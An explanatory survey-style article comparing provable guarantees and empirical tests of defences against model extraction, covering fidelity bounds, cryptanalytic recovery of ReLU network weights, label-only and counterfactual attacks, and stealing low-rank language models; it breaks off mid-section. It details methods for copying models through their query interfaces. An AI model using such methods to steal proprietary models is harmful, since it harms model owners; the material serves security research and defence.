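# Provable guarantees against model extraction attacks, compared with empirical tests of defences

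## What model extraction is and what a guarantee against it would say

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs. It became a practical worry once companies began to sell access to their models. A customer sends an input, such as an image or a paragraph of text, and pays for each output, while the model itself stays on the company's servers. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers of many such services could recover a model's secret parameters with few queries. Researchers have since proposed defences that make the outputs less precise, limit or monitor queries, or embed marks that could help an owner recognise a stolen copy. Evidence on how well these defences work comes from proofs, which establish limits on a copy's quality under stated assumptions, and from tests, which run an attack and measure the quality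 of the resulting copy.

### The attacker's position

In a model extraction attack, the attacker queries a target model and uses the answers to build a copy. In the standard attack, the attacker gathers inputs, sends them to the target's interface, records the answers, and trains a model on the resulting pairs. With language models this is called distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and it is the attack AI companies describe when they report extraction campaigns. Other attacks solve for the target's parameters directly, without training a model, which can work when the answers are exact and the target is simple. Names for the two models vary. In their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) found papers that call the target an oracle, a victim or a mentor, and the copy a knockoff, a clone or a student.

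An attacker's strength depends partly on what each query returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks interfaces from those that return only the most likely label, through those that add confidence scores, to those that expose the logits, the raw numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities. Strength also depends on side information, which is whatever the attacker knows without querying, such as public data for the same task, a pretrained model or the target's architecture. A third factor is the query budget, the total number of queries the attacker can make over all accounts, which is often set by money. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per online prediction, so a million queries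 would have cost $100.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

"A good copy" can mean several things. Write f(x) for the target's answer to an input x, g(x) for the copy's answer, and y for the correct answer. Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals:

- Task accuracy is the probability that g(x) = y, for inputs from the task the model serves. It measures how often the copy is right, whether or not it agrees with the target.
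- Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x), for inputs from a stated distribution D. Where the outputs are numbers or probabilities, a measure of closeness takes the place of strict equality.
- Functional equivalence means g(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the target. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the original network from the rescaled one.

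Two copies of a model can have the same accuracy but different fidelity. Suppose there are 100 test inputs with two possible labels, and the target gets 90 of them right. Copy A errs on the same ten inputs as the target, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 100%. Copy B errs on ten other inputs. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it disagrees with the target on twenty inputs, so its fidelity is 80%. A copy that made no mistakes would have a fidelity of 90%, lower than copy A's.

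An attacker's motive determines which copy they prefer. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, argue that a thief who wants to stop paying for the service cares about accuracy, so copy B would be enough. An attacker who is gathering information for a further attack on the target cares about fidelity. This attacker can search for inputs that fool the copy, and those inputs are more likely to fool the target too if the copy makes the same mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot conclude that defenders have to specify which kind of extraction a defence is meant to prevent.

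Accuracy still limits how low fidelity can be, because the target and the copy agree whenever both are right. Fidelity, measured on the task's own inputs, is therefore at least the target's accuracy plus the copy's accuracy minus one. If the target is 90% accurate, an 80% cap on fidelity still allows copy B, which is exactly as accurate as the original. An owner worried about theft would need a cap well below 80%.

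### The certificate in symbols

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe extraction as a formal experiment. The attacker knows the general class of functions to which the target belongs, puts at most q questions to it, and outputs a copy. The attack counts as successful if the copy's error stays under a threshold with at least a stated probability, whichever member of the class the target happens to be. A certificate turns this around. It has the following form:

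For every attacker A in the class 𝒜 that makes at most q queries, Pr[ fidelity of A's copy ≤ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

For instance, if q = 100,000, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, an attacker in the class has at most a 1% chance of producing a copy that agrees with the target on more than 85% of inputs, however the attacker chooses the 100,000 queries.

"For every attacker in 𝒜" is the most important part of the guarantee, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Consider a defence that flips each yes-or-no label at random with a fixed probability below one half. An attacker who asks each question once trains on many wrong labels, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover the true labels with moderately more queries by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. In their experiments, copying a linear classifier with 64 input features almost exactly took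 900 queries, or $0.09, when the labels were correct. When the interface flipped 40% of the labels, which would also have given honest customers the wrong answer 40% of the time, a noise-tolerant algorithm still copied the classifier for $3.65.

The class 𝒜 also determines which attackers the proof leaves out. It may contain only attackers with limited computing time, or only those who hold certain data. A bound for attackers who send queries and read answers does not cover one who measures the chip's power consumption. Jagielski and colleagues note that an earlier group recovered a network's weights this way.

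For a single fixed target, no bound can hold against every possible program, because one of them already contains the target's parameters and prints them without making any queries. A proof has to rule this case out, either by restricting what members of 𝒜 know beforehand or by treating the target as a random draw from a larger class. Showing that no universal attack exists does not help the owner much either, because it means only that each attacker fails on some target in the class, which may not be the owner's.

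The budget q has to be finite. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) that an attacker with unlimited queries could search the whole input space, and that the owner can do little to prevent this without making the model worse. The budget also has to cover all accounts together, since an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

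The cap of 1 − ε on agreement has no meaning until the guarantee specifies which inputs it covers. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier and found that they agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the original, and 60.2% of random-noise images. A cap of 70% would be false for ordinary test images, though these particular copies would have stayed within it on the other two kinds of input.

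The remaining parameter, δ, allows for the chance that an attacker succeeds by luck. The probability is taken over the attacker's random choices, any randomness in the defence and, if the proof assumes that the target is drawn at random, that draw too.

The formula does not account for how well the interface serves honest users. An interface that returns the same answer to every query satisfies the formula, because it leaks nothing about the target. A certificate is therefore worth having only together with a limit on utility loss, the amount by which the defence worsens the answers that honest users receive.

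### What the attacker could build without asking

The value of a proof that no copy of a model can exceed 96% fidelity depends on how faithful a copy the attacker could have built without any queries.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that its makers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. Two networks trained only on ImageNet's own labels, without access to the target, reached fidelities of 93.93% and 95.11%, by a lenient measure that looks at the five top-ranked classes. Networks of the same two designs trained on the target's answers to all 1.3 million images reached 94.64% and 96.24%, so the queries raised fidelity by 0.71 and 1.13 percentage points. For this target, a guarantee that capped fidelity at 95% would have been false even if the attacker made no queries, and a cap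 of 97% would not have ruled out any of the attack's results.

F₀ is the best fidelity that attackers in 𝒜 can reach when q = 0. No defence of the interface can push the cap below F₀, because it doesn't affect an attacker who sends no queries. The defence controls only the distance between F₀ and 1 − ε. In practice, evaluators have to estimate F₀ by training models without queries, and the best of those may not be the best possible. The estimate may therefore be too low, but this error is in the safe direction because it makes the leak through the interface look larger than it is.

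F₀ depends on the attacker's side information, a point central to Shafran and colleagues' argument. They gave an attacker part of the target's own training data and compared three sources of labels: the target's full probability scores, the target's bare labels, and the data's true labels. The copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, an attacker with half the training data reached 92.09% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.54%. By the arithmetic above, that copy agreed with the target on at least 87.6% of test images. Since true labels work about as well, an attacker could reach roughly that fidelity without querying the target.

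Shafran and colleagues infer that the literature often exaggerates the practical threat. The numbers support this for an attacker who already has plenty of data and can get labels cheaply, but they make an exception for fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive. Queries also help an attacker with little data much more. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, extra queries on other images improved the copy's performance by up to 50%; with half the set, the gain was at most 1.4%. An attacker with no data can generate synthetic images instead, but the method they examined needs some 20 million queries. Having the whole dataset labelled commercially costs about $2,400, so the attack saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. For an attacker with no data, F₀ is close to guessing, so a cap of 80% would be a substantial guarantee, whereas the same cap would be impossible against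 the attacker with half the data.

### Attacks give lower bounds, certificates give upper bounds

Let F*(q) be the highest fidelity that any attacker in 𝒜 can reach with q queries, ignoring successes that happen with probability δ or less. Nobody observes F*(q) directly. A successful attack proves that F*(q) is at least the fidelity the attack reliably reached, and a certificate proves that it is at most 1 − ε. A failed attack proves neither bound, since a better attacker might succeed with the same number of queries.

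A better training method can produce a much closer copy from the same number of queries. In another of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the target's answers to 250 queries gave a copy with 53.61% fidelity. With the same target and the same 250 queries, MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, raised fidelity to 88.79%, which was higher than ordinary training achieved with 4,000 queries. Anyone who tested only ordinary training and took its result as the most an attacker could achieve with 250 queries would have underestimated fidelity by at least 35 percentage points.

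An attack sometimes determines F* exactly. A linear regression model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. If the answers are exact, F* is then 1, and no certificate is possible at that budget or any larger one. For most models, the lower bound on F* from the best attack is below the upper bound from the best proof, if there is one, and F* could be anywhere between them.

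Tests can also count against a certificate. If an attacker inside 𝒜 beats the cap more often than δ allows, there is a mistake in the proof or in the software that implements it. If the successful attacker falls outside 𝒜, the theorem still holds but covers the wrong attackers. Failed attacks are also evidence, and their strength depends on the attacker. A fixed attacker runs a known method unchanged, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method in response. A defence that has withstood capable adaptive attackers deserves more confidence than one that has faced only fixed ones, but this confidence is inductive and comes with no ε or δ.

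Most of the evidence for existing defences is of this inductive kind. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that defences rest largely on tests against specific attacks. They called for "certifiable bounds on model extraction success probability" that would hold against any attack within defined constraints. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical framework, similarly begins by observing that attacks and defences often lack both a theoretical foundation and standard evaluation criteria. Oliynyk and colleagues observed in 2023 that attackers can fool many of the defences, and that others work only under specific conditions.

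A bound on "success probability" must define success, because a copy with 85% fidelity may be good enough for a thief but useless for reconnaissance. Zhao and colleagues credit a few defences with theoretical guarantees, including ModelGuard and QUEEN, which try to limit the information each answer reveals. A theorem about that information becomes a certificate against extraction only if someone uses it to derive a limit on how good the copy can be.

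## Proofs that copying succeeds when answers are exact

For some kinds of model, researchers have proved that an attacker who gets exact answers can rebuild the model, either perfectly or to any precision they choose, within a known number of queries. No certificate can hold for such a model unless its owner changes the answers, restricts the inputs or allows fewer queries.

### Linear models

An attacker can recover a linear regression model with d input features from d + 1 exact answers. The model computes f(x) = a·x + b, where a is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and a·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. One way is to query the all-zero input, which returns b, and then raise each feature from zero to one in turn, which changes the answer by that feature's weight. For 64 features, this takes 65 queries, which would have cost less than a cent at the old Amazon price.

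The number d + 1 is also the minimum for an attacker who starts out knowing none of the weights. After d queries, the attacker has d equations in d + 1 unknowns, which infinitely many linear models satisfy. A certificate for exact answers can therefore hold only for budgets of d queries or fewer, and each weight the attacker already knows lowers that limit by one.

Returning probabilities instead of raw numbers doesn't protect a logistic regression model. The model passes a·x + b through a fixed S-shaped curve to get a probability. An attacker can invert the curve, so exact probabilities give the same equations as raw numbers.

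A linear classifier answers "yes" when a·x is at least b and "no" otherwise, so a label alone gives the attacker an inequality, which reveals less than an equation. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any batch of labels, a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) can determine whether all the linear classifiers that fit the batch agree on a new input. If they do, the attacker knows the target's label for that input without querying it.

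Suppose there is a single feature, and the target returned "no" at 0.3 and "yes" at 0.6. Every input below 0.3 must then be a "no" and every input above 0.6 a "yes". If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these two labels fix the answers to 70% of them, so the copy's fidelity is at least 70% whatever the attacker guesses between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some services return a label together with a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that the model classifies the other way. For example, a bank that turns down a loan application might tell the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual explanation can reveal the boundary of a linear classifier, however many features it has.

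The proof uses the fact that the boundary between "yes" and "no" is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Under Euclidean distance, the shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle. The shift from the original input to the counterfactual is therefore parallel to the list of weights a, so it gives the weights up to a common factor whose size doesn't affect the labels. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, which determines b. One ordinary label then settles which side is "yes".

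For the boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the input (3, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1.8, 0.6), so the shift from the input is (−1.2, 0.6). Its two parts are in the ratio 2 to −1, the same ratio as the weights. Substituting the boundary point into 2x₁ − x₂ gives 2 × 1.8 − 0.6 = 3, which is the constant.

The theorem holds for any distance that comes from a differentiable norm, meaning roughly that the set of points within a fixed distance has no corners. It fails for polyhedral distances, where that set has flat faces and corners. One such distance is the largest change in any single feature. By this measure, the nearest boundary point to (3, 0) is (2, 1), a shift of (−1, 1). Any two weights of opposite sign would give a diagonal shift, so this one shows that the signs differ but not how large the weights are. A second query, at (−1, 1), returns (1, −1), and the line through the two counterfactuals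 is the boundary. Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough in d dimensions, or 2d − 1 if the first few queries happen to land on the boundary.

Those figures are upper bounds on what the attacker needs. The owner wants a lower bound, and a counting argument gives one for a particular polyhedral distance, the sum of the absolute changes over all features. Suppose one feature has a larger weight than all the others. The shortest way to cross the boundary is then to change that feature alone, so every counterfactual changes only that feature, and the size of the change gives one equation. Once the attacker has fixed the overall scale, d unknowns remain, so with fewer than d counterfactuals, other classifiers would have produced exactly the same explanations.

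The choice of distance therefore provably raises the number of explanations an attacker needs from one to at least d. This gain is small in practice. A credit model with 100 features could not be recovered exactly from 99 explanations, but a bank might issue that many in a morning.

Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which lie a known distance beyond the boundary so that a small later change does not undo them. The attacker then needs an ordinary label for each explanation, which doubles the number of queries for polyhedral distances. All these theorems assume that every feature is a real number the attacker can set freely, and that the explanation is exactly the nearest one. Real services often have features that applicants cannot change, and often compute explanations approximately. The theorems do not establish whether copying succeeds or fails in those cases.

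### Recovering a ReLU network from its kinks

Networks made of ReLU units are linear in pieces, and the pieces join where a unit's input equals zero. For example, the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1 has one input and one hidden unit. Its graph is flat at 1 until x = 2, where 2x − 4 equals zero, and then rises with slope 6. From the flat value, the position of the join and the change in slope, an observer can write down 6·ReLU(x − 2) + 1, which has different weights from the target but computes the same function.

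The argument for a network with one hidden layer and many inputs and units goes as follows.

1. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x + c), with its own weights w and constant c. It switches between off and on along the flat surface where w·x + c = 0.
2. Away from these surfaces the network is linear, and the answers to nearby inputs give its slope in every direction.
3. On crossing one surface, only one unit changes state. The contributions of all the other units are the same on both sides, so they cancel when the observer subtracts one set of slopes from the other. The remainder is w times a single unknown number.
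4. The position of the kink gives c up to the same unknown number, since w·x + c is zero there. The size of this number does not matter, because rescaling a unit leaves the outputs unchanged.
5. Its sign does matter, and the kink does not reveal it. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the same kink and differ only by z, which is linear. The observer needs a separate test to find out on which side the unit is on.
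6. Once all the hidden units are known, the output is a linear function of them, and the remaining weights come from solving equations.

The same argument applies to deeper networks, one layer at a time. An attacker who has the first layer can compute its outputs for any input, which leaves a network with one layer fewer to extract. The second layer's switching surfaces are bent in the input space but flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. The main complication is that around half of the units are off at any given input. Weights leading out of those units have no effect there, so the attacker has to combine what they learn at several of a unit's kinks to recover all its incoming weights.

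Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this argument into a working attack. They borrowed methods from cryptanalysis and reasoned that neural networks were unlikely to resist them, because cryptographers had needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attacks using chosen inputs, and nobody designs neural networks with that aim. If arithmetic is infinitely precise, their idealised attack produces a copy that gives the same output as the target on every input.

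Using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, they copied a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters. This took 2^21.5 queries, about three million, and less than an hour. At the Amazon price, three million queries would have cost about $300. The copy's output never differed from the target's by more than 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. For a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, about 370,000 queries gave a worst-case error of 2^−40.4, less than a trillionth.

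The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as input, and sees the full numerical output at 64-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues thought the attack's only fundamental assumption was that the network uses ReLU units. The attack was also limited to shallow networks because, in general, finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the number of units.

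### Deeper networks

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million parameters. However, they assumed the weights were already known up to sign, and nobody could yet recover those from queries in the deeper layers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks starting from queries alone had not got past the third hidden layer.

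Liu and colleagues give the first polynomial-time attack that covers every step from queries to a copy. They used it on trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the target's. The attack recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but the few missing ones mattered on about a quarter of inputs. The share of weights recovered is therefore a poor guide to fidelity.

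The attack could not recover some of the missing weights. A weight connecting a unit to one in the next layer has no effect at the later unit's kinks if the earlier unit is off at all of them. Liu and colleagues found that examining twice as many kinks did not help. When they moved to 16 units per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

### Copying from labels alone

Returning only the label, a natural defence, leaves information an attacker can use even though it hides the slopes. The boundary between two labels, say "dog" and "cat", is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a unit's switching surface. An attacker who can trace the boundary can find those bends and use them to copy the model.

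*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory produces a functionally equivalent copy from labels. The attack needed exponential time, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported that the networks it handled had at most four hidden units. This second paper reduced both the number of queries and the running time to polynomial, and reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with four hidden layers.

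Ito, Miura and Todo have since qualified that result in two papers. One of these papers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), points out that the attack needs to find kinks for every unit, but in trained networks some units are on for practically every input. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches such a unit off grows exponentially with depth. If the unit never switches off, no number of queries is enough.

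This protects the weights more than the behaviour. A unit that is always on acts as a linear function, and Ito and colleagues show how to recover its effect from kinks in the next layer. The resulting copy agrees with the target as long as the unit stays on, which is almost always. A proof that an attacker cannot recover the weights therefore does not by itself limit the copy's fidelity.

The other qualification is that the sign-recovery step in the experiment with 935,370 parameters read values from inside the target that a real attacker could not see, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. A later demonstration by Carlini and colleagues used labels alone, but on an artificial network whose weights made the signs easy to find.

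Ito and colleagues then ran the whole attack from labels on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies matched the target's label on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figures do not directly measure fidelity on the pictures of digits and clothes the networks were trained for. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another polynomial-time method for the signs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the requirement that the attacker know the network's layout.

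In the label-only attack, Ito and colleagues used about 5 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. At $0.0001 per query, those attacks would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million, for networks with about 14,000 parameters that anyone could train on a free public dataset. A polynomial attack can still be far beyond any real budget, because "polynomial" describes only how the cost grows. These attacks show that hiding the scores does not make copying impossible in principle. They do not rule out a certificate for a service that caps each attacker at a million queries, because a certificate applies to a particular query budget q.

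### Language models of low rank

The attacks above apply to fully connected ReLU networks that take lists of real numbers as input. Language models take text, and the main theorem about copying them concerns the probabilities they assign, regardless of their architecture.

A model of text can be described by a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the model's probability for that continuation after that opening. The table is far too large to write down, but it may have low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Only the current state affects what comes next, so with ten states every row is a mixture of ten basic rows, one for each state, however long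 the text.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any low-rank distribution. The attacker needs conditional queries, which means choosing an opening and seeing how the model continues it, much as a customer does with a prompt. An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues also required the distribution to have a property that holds only in restricted cases. Liu and Moitra remove that requirement.

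No certificate for a low-rank model can therefore cover all efficient attackers at every polynomial budget if the interface lets them choose the openings freely. Keeping the architecture secret would not help, because the algorithm uses only the outputs. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models. Liu and Moitra chose low rank because it is simple enough to analyse, and their theorem does not show that any deployed language model has it. A high rank would not prove a model safe either, since the theorem would not apply to it.

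### Extraction as active learning

These results belong to active learning, an older subject in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled instead of learning from whatever examples it receives. The usual aim is to save on human labelling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that an extraction attacker has the same problem, except that the target model supplies the labels.

An attacker who chooses which inputs to query can need far fewer labels than one who relies on randomly drawn examples. Suppose the target model takes one feature between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" above some threshold. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, and locates the threshold to within a millionth after 20 queries. With randomly drawn examples, similar precision takes on the order of a million labels.

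Copying a linear classifier with d features to within error ε takes about d/ε labels with random examples, or about d·log(1/ε) with active learning under certain assumptions about the input distribution. Ignoring constant factors, a copy with 64 features and 0.1% error takes roughly 64,000 labels with random examples and several hundred with active learning.

A theorem about an active learner can limit what certificates guarantee. If the learner is among the attackers in 𝒜 and reliably reduces its error to ε within q queries for every target in some class, then no certificate at budget q can cap fidelity below 1 − ε on the same inputs for any target in that class. Advances in active learning therefore reduce the guarantees that certificates can offer, even when the research isn't about model extraction.

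Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish two kinds of active learner. One picks from a supply of natural inputs, such as real photographs. The other makes up any input it likes. They call this query synthesis and think it describes an attacker better. Rejecting artificial inputs would do little to protect a linear classifier, because learners restricted to natural inputs can also reach the d·log(1/ε) rate if the inputs follow a sufficiently regular distribution. It would do more against the cryptanalytic attacks on ReLU networks, which depend on submitting inputs that differ by tiny, carefully chosen amounts.

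### Random noise and repeated queries

All the attacks on linear models and ReLU networks described so far use exact answers, so an obvious defence is to add noise. If the noise is independent for every answer, the attacker can still repeat each query and take the majority answer, as described earlier. The protection then depends on how many repeats the attacker needs.

Suppose the interface flips each yes-or-no answer with probability 0.3 and the attacker sends each input n times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than

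exp(−2n(0.5 − 0.3)²) = exp(−0.08n).

With 58 repeats, the bound is 0.97%. The exact chance is lower, about 0.1%, and is already just below 1% after 31 repeats.

An attack needs many correct labels at once, and the earlier attack on a 64-feature classifier needed 900. By the same bound, repeating every query 143 times gives the attacker at least a 99% chance of getting all 900 right and raises the price from $0.09 to $12.87. The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so an attack that needed a thousand times as many labels would require only a little over 50% more repeats per label. Algorithms designed for noisy answers do better than plain repetition, as the earlier figure of $3.65 at 40% noise shows.

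The owner can force an attacker to repeat each query more times by moving the flip probability closer to one half. At 49%, the same calculation gives about 57,000 repeats per query. But honest customers, who ask once, would then get answers that are barely more reliable than chance.

Averaging repeated queries doesn't work if the owner always gives the same noisy answer to the same input, either by storing past answers or by computing the noise from the input with a secret key. The attacker then has to average over different inputs. If the flips at different inputs are independent, 58 inputs very close together do nearly as well as 58 repeats with fresh noise, because a linear classifier gives them all the same correct label unless the boundary runs between them. The owner could prevent this by flipping the answers to neighbouring inputs together, but whole groups of similar customers would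 then get wrong answers.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined a related defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that varies its answers according to the input. It was more resistant to algorithms that synthesise their queries, but an ordinary learner using randomly drawn examples could still defeat it.

Fixed noise can also make a true certificate misleading. Suppose a secret rule flips the answers to 30% of inputs in a pattern that no attacker can predict. On inputs the attacker has not queried, a copy can be expected to match the published answers at most about 70% of the time, so a certificate that caps fidelity slightly above that level would be true. Yet an attacker who averages out the noise can still learn the underlying classifier almost perfectly, and their copy would then give better answers than the service itself. A meaningful certificate would have to cap fidelity to the model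 as it was before the owner added the noise.

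## Proofs that copying is hard

Certifying a defence requires a proof that every attacker in a stated class fails. The proof can show that an attacker gets too few answers to identify the target model, whatever the attacker does with them. It can also show that finding the model from the answers would take more computation than any attacker can do, even if the answers identify it in principle.

### Counting the possible answers

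Suppose the attacker knows that the target is one of N models, and each answer takes one of k values. After q queries there are at most k^q possible sequences of answers. An attacker who follows a fixed rule, choosing each query in light of the answers so far, ends up with one copy per sequence and so can produce at most k^q different copies. To be sure of finding the right model, the attacker needs k^q to be at least N, which means

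q ≥ log N / log k.

With 2^20 models (about a million) and yes/no answers, the bound is 20 queries. With 1,024 possible answers, the bound is two queries. For a linear regression model with 64 features, whose weights and answers are 64-bit numbers, the bound is 65 queries, the same number that the attack in the previous section uses.

This argument assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power, and it also limits the attacker's probability of success. If the target is drawn at random from the N models, an attacker with q queries identifies it with probability at most k^q/N. With ten yes/no answers and 2^20 models, that probability is at most 1 in 1,024. The same limit applies to an attacker who makes random choices, because that attacker is a random mixture of attackers with fixed rules.

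Most attackers don't need to identify the target exactly, so a proof that limits fidelity must also count approximate copies. If no single copy reaches the desired fidelity for more than M of the N models, the chance of success is at most M·k^q/N. For example, suppose the models are 2^20 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and the inputs are evenly spread. A copy with its threshold at 0.5 has at least 95% fidelity to every target whose threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so M is about a tenth of N. The bound then falls from 20 queries to four, and repeated halving reaches 95% fidelity in four.

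### How many queries are enough

Learning theory supplies a matching guarantee for the attacker. Suppose the attacker draws inputs at random from the distribution D, records the target's labels, and outputs any of the N models that fits them all. A model that disagrees with the target on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, uses the same step to replace queries with random samples. There are fewer than N such bad models, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^m, which is at most N·exp(−εm). This drops to δ once

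m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 2^20 models, 5% error and 99% confidence, the right-hand side is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, so 370 random queries are enough. A computer can quickly check a million candidates against 370 labels. Therefore, no certificate for a class of this size can cap fidelity below 95% at a budget of 370 queries, whichever models the class contains.

The bound grows with the logarithm of N, so it rises slowly as the class gets larger. A classifier with 100,480 parameters of 64 bits each, the size of the digit classifier in the previous section, is one of at most 2^6,430,720 models. The labels for about 89 million random inputs would contain enough information to copy it with 95% fidelity, and would cost about $8,900 at the old Amazon price. But an attacker cannot try every candidate model, and if a classifier like this is hard to copy at that budget, the reason must be computing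 time.

### Answers that carry less than one bit

A noisy yes/no answer gives the attacker less than one bit of information. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, extend the counting bound to such answers. They were studying attacks on language models, including attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, but the secret can equally be the identity of the target model. If the secret has N equally likely values and each answer carries I bits of information about it, an attacker who fails with probability at most δ needs

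q ≥ ((1 − δ)·log₂ N − 1) / I.

With 2^20 models and δ = 1%, the numerator is 18.8, so the attacker needs at least 19 queries if each answer carries a full bit. If the interface flips each answer with probability 0.3, each answer carries at most about 0.119 bits and the bound rises to 159 queries.

The derivation assumes that, given the secret, the answers are independent and identically distributed. This excludes an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers. The bound also covers such attackers if I is the most that any answer could reveal, however much the attacker already knew. The 0.119 bits in the example is such a maximum.

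Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, log₂(1/δ)/I, which cannot hold in general. If the secret is a single bit and one answer reveals it, one query is enough to eliminate error, but the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error of 1%.

### One odd cell in ten billion

Identifying some targets can take far more queries than the counting bound. In an example from Angluin, the target outputs "yes" for one 20-bit string and "no" for all others. There are again 2^20 possible targets, but each "no" rules out only one, so an attacker may need 1,048,575 queries to identify the target. The 370 random queries still give a copy with 95% fidelity.

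Jagielski and colleagues build the same kind of function out of ReLU units. Three units can produce a bump that is above zero only when one feature lies in a chosen interval. The network adds the bumps for several features and subtracts a constant, so that a final ReLU outputs zero unless every feature is inside its interval. With ten features that take ten values each, 30 of these hidden units are enough to make the output nonzero for only one of the 10^10 combinations.

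If the owner placed the odd cell at random, an attacker making a million queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. This holds even for attackers with unlimited computing power who see the full numerical output. In general, Jagielski and colleagues prove that exact extraction takes on the order of p^k queries when k features have p possible values each. For ten pixels with 256 shades each, that is about 10^24 queries.

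A copy that always outputs zero needs no queries, and it disagrees with the target on one in ten billion evenly spread inputs. F₀, the fidelity available without queries, is therefore 99.99999999%. The theorem about exact extraction is correct, but it doesn't usefully limit a copy's fidelity.

Choosing different inputs would not protect the owner, because behaviour that often matters on D also shows up often in samples from D. Suppose one ordinary customer query in ten fell into the odd cell. A copy that ignored the cell would lose 10% of its fidelity, but an attacker who sent ordinary inputs would hit the cell after about ten tries.

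The same distinction applies to checking a copy. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who can read both sets of weights, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. In their construction, one network always outputs zero, and the other outputs a nonzero value only if some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total. Finding such a subset is a standard hard problem. Estimating fidelity is easy by comparison. If two models agree on 300 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs.

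### Functions that look random

A model would be hardest to copy if each of its answers were set by an independent coin toss, because even a million answers would not help an attacker predict the next. But nobody could run such a model, since a table of answers for every 100-bit input would need 2^100 entries.

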